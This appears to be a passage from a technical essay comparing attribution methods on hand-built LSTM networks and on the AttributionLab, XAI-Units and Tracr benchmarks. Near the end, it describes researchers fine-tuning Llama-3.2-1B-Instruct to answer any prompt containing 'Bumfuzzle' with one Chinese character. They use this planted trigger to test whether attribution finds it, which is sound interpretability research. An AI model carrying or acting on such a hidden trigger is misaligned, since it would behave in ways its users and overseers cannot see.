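All three letters, including the *c*, score 0.64. If the *c* were really absent, the string would be *ab* and the answer would still be True.

In a string that contains a pair, occlusion gives a letter a nonzero score when the letters after it contain no pair. It therefore colours the shortest ending of the string that contains a pair. In *aacb* the first *a* is blank, because the *acb* after it still contains a pair, and the other three letters are coloured. In *abcab* only the final *ab* is coloured, although every letter belongs to a pair.

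### Brackets

Every gradient-based method gives a score of zero everywhere on the bracket network. Hao attributes this to saturation. The network computes the candidate for the top of the stack by multiplying a sum by 50 and taking the tanh, which gives $\tanh(38)$ for the smallest possible sum. The slope there is around $4 \times 10^{-33}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic turns into zero.

That explains saliency and gradient × input, but not IG. For a string whose answer is `]`, the logit for `]` is 0.76 on the actual input and 0 on the baseline. Exact IG scores must add up to that difference, so they can't all be zero. The zeros probably come from computing the integral numerically. The candidate swings from 0 to nearly ±1 within about the first hundredth of the path and is flat for the rest, so a program that samples the slope at evenly spaced points can miss the only part where it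 isn't zero.

LRP has its one real success here. It divides relevance in proportion to the terms of a sum, so it doesn't matter that the slope is zero. Take `[([]`, where the answer is `)`. When the last bracket arrives, the two places below the top hold `[` and `(`, and the network computes

$$1 \times (-0.76) + 2 \times 0.76 = 0.76$$

The `(` contributes twice the total and the `[` contributes −1 times the total. Multiplying these shares by the logit of 0.76 gives the matching `(` a score of about 1.5 and the outer `[` about −0.8. Hao saw this pattern throughout his sample. Where the matching bracket isn't the last symbol, LRP also colours the other open brackets, more faintly the deeper they are in the stack, and gives brackets of the opposite type negative scores. The last unclosed bracket has the strongest colour, as it should. For the answer None, opening brackets get negative scores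 because they are evidence that the stack isn't empty.

Occlusion finds the matching bracket on some strings and misses it on others. For example, it fails on `[[([`, where the answer is `]` and the final bracket should have the highest score. Occlusion replaces that bracket with a row of zeros, which has the same effect on the top of the stack as a closing bracket. The network discards the `(` and exposes the `[` below it. The answer is still `]`, with the same logit, so the final bracket scores zero even though it determined the original answer.

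### The ablation test

Hao also compared the methods by ablation on the two SP networks. From each of 100 random strings containing a pair, he deleted the letter with the highest score, recalculated the heatmap, and repeated this until no pair was left. He then averaged the share of the string he had to delete, so lower is better. Deleting letters doesn't create unfamiliar inputs here, a usual worry with ablation, because any string over the four letters is valid.

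| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| IG | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |

Deleting letters at random took 96.1% of the string, and the best possible order of deletion took 42.7%.

On the counter network, IG comes close to the optimum. Saliency does slightly worse than random deletion, probably because it gives higher scores to letters near the end, so a pair near the beginning keeps the answer True until almost everything after it has been deleted. On the automaton network, three methods have identical results because they all highlight only the last letter and so delete the string from the end backwards.

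The test is much more lenient than a comparison with the expected heatmaps. LRP never marks the *a* in *acb*, yet it scores about as well as gradient × input on the counter network, because deleting either letter of a pair destroys the pair. Occlusion has the best result on the automaton network even though it colours the irrelevant *c* in *acb*. A low score means a method tends to rank some letter worth deleting near the top, and a method can do that while leaving out half the relevant letters or colouring some irrelevant ones.

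## Do the failures lie in the methods or in the test?

Hao's test of a method is fair only if the scores are calculated accurately, a row of zeros is a reasonable stand-in for a missing letter, and the expected heatmap is correct. Even then, a method that fails on a network built by hand might work well enough on a trained one.

### Errors in the calculation

One of Hao's experiments seems to be strong evidence against IG. He built several versions of the counter network for the SP task, differing only in the constant $u$, and ran the gradient-based methods on *accb*. At $u = 8$, 16 and 64, the size of a counter's step, $\tanh(u)$, is practically 1, so the three networks behave almost identically on every string, but their IG heatmaps looked different. The axiom of implementation invariance is that networks that compute the same function should get the same scores. Hao granted that the axiom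 isn't technically violated, because these three functions aren't exactly equal, but he concluded that the intuition behind it fails in practice.

Scores calculated from his published weights suggest another cause. The table gives the scores of the *a* and the *b*. Both *c*s score zero throughout.

| $u$ | True score | Gradient × input, *a* | Gradient × input, *b* | Exact IG, *a* | Exact IG, *b* |
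|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 3.46 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 8, 16 or 64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The first row doesn't belong in the comparison. Hao describes all these networks as identical classifiers, but the one with $u = 0.6$ gets *accb* wrong.

The table confirms a real weakness in gradient × input. The score of the *a* depends on the slope of the gate it opens. At $u = 0.7$ that gate still has some slope, and the *a* scores 0.24. At $u = 1$ the gate is within a millionth of fully open, and the score drops to practically nothing, although the *a* does the same job in both networks. By $u = 8$ the candidates are saturated too, and the score of the *b* also vanishes.

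The exact IG scores, by contrast, are the same for $u = 8$, 16 and 64. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along IG's path, a letter's step is $\tanh(u\alpha)$. In all three networks, the step rises from 0 to almost 1 through the same values, only sooner when $u$ is larger. The gate opens when the step reaches about 0.55, at $\alpha = 0.077$ for $u = 8$ and at $\alpha = 0.010$ for $u = 64$. Exact IG attributes the jump in the True score to the *a* wherever on the path it occurs.

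Sampling the path at a limited number of points can exaggerate such a sudden jump as well as miss it. Hao's paper doesn't give the number of points. With 50 evenly spaced points ($\alpha = 0.02, 0.04, \ldots, 1$), the *a* would score 0.69 at $u = 8$, 1.38 at $u = 16$ and 0 at $u = 64$. The exact score is 0.50 in all three cases. Coarse sampling alone could explain the different heatmaps, as it probably explains the blank IG heatmaps on the bracket network. Since the scores should add up to the True score of 0.76, a score of 1.38 would have suggested an error.

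Software can also go wrong in less obvious ways. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built a set of small networks with known behaviour to serve as unit tests for attribution methods. One of their hand-set networks turns its inputs into probabilities for several classes. Some inputs add the same amount to every class's logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so those inputs should score zero. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the widely used Captum library, gave them large scores, with an average error of 62.9. The method's inventors had recommended a correction for scores calculated on the logits, but Captum applied it to scores calculated on the probabilities. When Lee and colleagues applied it as intended, the error fell to zero. On a trained network the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so the bug would have been easy to miss there.

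### What stands for a missing letter?

Occlusion and IG both compare the input with a baseline. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) used image networks with hand-set weights to study how much the choice of baseline matters. Their main network identifies which colour covers the most pixels in an image with several coloured patches. It counts the pixels of each colour on a fixed list, so every pixel in a patch matters equally and the background doesn't matter.

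The background is a very dark grey, with red, green and blue values of 20 out of 255. To pass the test, a method had to score at least 0.5 on a measure combining precision and recall. IG and occlusion both passed when the baseline was that grey and failed when it was pure black, a common default, though a viewer would hardly notice the difference between the two shades. IG multiplies each slope by the distance from the baseline, and with a black baseline that distance is no longer zero for the background pixels, so they can get nonzero scores.

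Zero is a good baseline only in Hao's two counter networks, where a row of zeros leaves every counter unchanged. In the other two networks, a row of zeros changes the state: it resets the automaton in one and removes the top bracket from the stack in the other.

Deleting letters from the automaton network's input instead of blanking them shows how much this matters. Deleting the *c* from *acb* leaves *ab*, and the True score stays at 0.64. Deleting the *a* or the *b* lowers it to 0. The three letters therefore get attribution scores of 0.64, 0 and 0.64, exactly the heatmap Hao expected, whereas blanking gave all three 0.64. But in *aacb*, deleting either *a* still changes nothing, because the other one remains. The choice of baseline explains the coloured *c*, but occlusion would miss repeated letters with any baseline that removes one letter at a time. Saliency and LRP don't use a baseline,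 so it can't explain their failures.

A bad baseline also seems to be partly the method's fault. Zhang and colleagues knew the right baseline because they had designed the network, but someone explaining a trained network has to guess and may well choose zeros.

Other experiments by Zhang and colleagues support Hao's decision to set the weights by hand. They trained a network on just two images, one for each class. Each image had a large object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and both objects differed between the classes. The network classified both images correctly. It still did so when shown only the edge objects, but it did no better than chance when shown only the central ones. An attribution method that marked the central objects as important would have seemed correct, even though the network wasn't relying on them. Two images are an extreme case, since larger datasets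 give a network fewer shortcuts, but the result shows that a network can be perfectly accurate without using the features its designers had in mind.

They also checked the ablation test and a reverse version that adds pixels to an image in order of their scores. When the network ignored unfamiliar colours, the reverse version's ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.42 with the true ranking. When they made the network react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do, the correlation fell to 0.02. The ablation test's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. These tests are a poor replacement for comparing methods against a known answer, even if that comparison has faults of its own.

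### Which heatmap is correct?

Hao expects the same heatmap from both SP networks, although they work in different ways. On the automaton network, LRP colours only the last letter. One could defend this because that letter supplies the only nonzero number in the final hidden state. The heatmap therefore describes the mechanism accurately, but it doesn't explain the output. Given *cdb*, the network would still output True if any other letter replaced the *b*.

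*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) shows how the mechanism can mislead even when we can follow every step. Its example automaton accepts every five-letter string with a *b* in the middle, so the third *b* of *bbbbb* is enough by itself. But when the automaton reads *bbbbb*, it reaches an accepting state after two letters and stays there, which makes the first two *b*s seem to be the reason.

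They propose to explain an answer by finding sets of letters that guarantee it, meaning that the automaton would give the same answer whatever letters were in the other positions. They keep only minimal sets, from which no letter can be dropped, and score each letter by the fraction of these sets that contain it.

In *aacb*, the first *a* and the *b* guarantee True, and so do the second *a* and the *b*. The *c* and the *b* don't, because *cccb* contains no pair. There are no other minimal sets, so the scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1, which match Hao's expected heatmap.

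The agreement holds for every string that contains a pair. A set of letters guarantees True exactly when it contains a pair. If it contains none, we can fill each other position with a copy of the nearest letter from the set to its left, or of the set's first letter if there is none to the left, without creating a pair. If the set is empty, we can fill the whole string with *a*s. The minimal sets are therefore the pairs, and a letter has a nonzero score if and only if it belongs to one, which is Hao's criterion. The string *abcab* has four pairs, so the scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

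On strings without a pair, the two standards give different heatmaps, both reasonable, because they answer different questions. Hao expects a blank heatmap for *aacc*, because nothing in it supports the answer True. Cuartas Granada and colleagues would explain why the automaton answers False. All four letters are necessary for that answer, since changing any one of them to a suitable letter creates a pair, so each would score 1.

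People could also disagree about how large the scores should be. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a group's winnings among its members, adds the letters in every order and credits the one that completes a pair. For *aacb* it gives each *a* one sixth and the *b* two thirds, so the *b* gets four times as much as an *a* instead of twice. Hao avoids this question on the SP task by asking only which letters have nonzero scores. On the counting task he does expect equal sizes, and occlusion's failure there is a matter of degree.

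Benchmarks that require exact scores can't avoid this problem. Lee and colleagues mostly define the correct scores by setting features to zero one after another and recording how the output changes. In one of their networks, a switch can cancel the effect of a number. They remove the switch first, so the number gets full credit and the switch gets the same amount with a minus sign. If they had removed the number first, both would have scored zero. The gradient-based methods return these zeros on the hand-set network, and the benchmark counts them as errors. In another network, a switch selects which of two weights applies to a number. They remove the number first in this case, so the switch gets no credit, which is close to LRP's rule for gates.

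Hao's expected heatmaps are better justified than these scores, at least for strings that contain a pair. We get the same relevant letters from the definition of the task as from a formal account of what guarantees the answer, and neither depends on the order in which we remove letters.

### From hand-set to trained networks

Attribution methods are supposed to work on any network of a given type, so failure on a single network is enough to refute that claim. Zhang and colleagues use their networks this way, treating a failure as informative and a pass as weak evidence about other networks. But people who use these methods want to know how often the methods fail on trained networks.

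Lee and colleagues provide some evidence on this question by running the same methods on hand-set networks and on networks trained for the same tasks. The table shows the average squared difference from the scores they consider correct, so lower is better.

| Task | Gradient × input, hand-set | Gradient × input, trained | IG, hand-set | IG, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A switch cancels a number | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
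| A switch selects a weight | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| A zero input changes the output | 11.899 | 0.953 | 0.000 | 0.345 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.066 | 0.000 | 0.034 |

The hand-set networks make gradient × input look much worse on two of the tasks, and better on another, than the trained networks do. On the task in which a switch cancels a number, the ranking of methods also changes. A method that estimates Shapley values by sampling is well ahead of IG on the hand-set network (0.055 against 0.175, where lower is better) and slightly behind it on the trained one (0.068 against 0.060). Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so the slopes seldom all vanish together. The comparison is imperfect because the trained networks make mistakes, and the scores that count as correct may not describe these networks accurately.

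This suggests that the gradient-based methods might do better on trained LSTMs than on Hao's networks, since the gates of trained LSTMs are usually less saturated, as in the counting LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained. LRP's failures are harder to blame on the test, because its trouble with gates doesn't depend on saturation.

Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to respond to any prompt containing the word "Bumfuzzle" with a single Chinese character. They then measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. Training a second version more aggressively made the response more reliable but cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 50% to 8%.

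| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| IG | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Removing tokens, a form of occlusion, gets a perfect score on the second version, partly because the test suits it, since there is one trigger word and removing it stops the response. IG does badly even on this version. Lee and colleagues point out that its path runs in a straight line between two tokens, through vectors that correspond to no token. The same problem arises with half-strength letters in Hao's automaton network.

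The first version's results are harder to interpret. In the reported evaluation it also responded to the trigger every time, yet no method scored above 0.08. The methods may all have failed, or other words in the prompt may have had unintended effects on the response. We can't easily tell which happened with a trained model, and Hao built networks by hand to avoid this problem.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates the work that Hao did by hand, but for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Its compiler turns a program into transformer weights. The program is written in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed to match what transformers can do. The compiler breaks the program into steps, translates each step into a block of the network, and gives each variable its own part of the network's internal vectors so that the variables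 don't interfere with one another. One example program calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are *x*. One block marks each *x* with a 1 and every other symbol with a 0, and the next block averages these numbers. Other example programs sort numbers or check whether brackets balance.

Lindner and colleagues suggested testing gradient-based attribution on compiled networks, but the early use they report tested a different kind of method. Conmy and colleagues (2023) used Tracr to evaluate a program that searches for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Because the circuit in a compiled network is already known, researchers can check whether the program finds it. Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement, since real language models are far too complicated to write as programs.

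They also found that a little training can change how a network of known design works. To make their sorting network more compact, they trained a single matrix that squeezes its internal vectors into fewer dimensions, leaving all the other weights fixed. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction). The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number. If training can change the method of calculation even under these restrictions, a freely trained network may have little in common with one built by hand for the same task.

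Hao encouraged other researchers to use his four LSTMs as benchmarks. AttributionLab, Tracr and XAI-Units build on the same basic idea, but none of them uses his networks or cites his paper.
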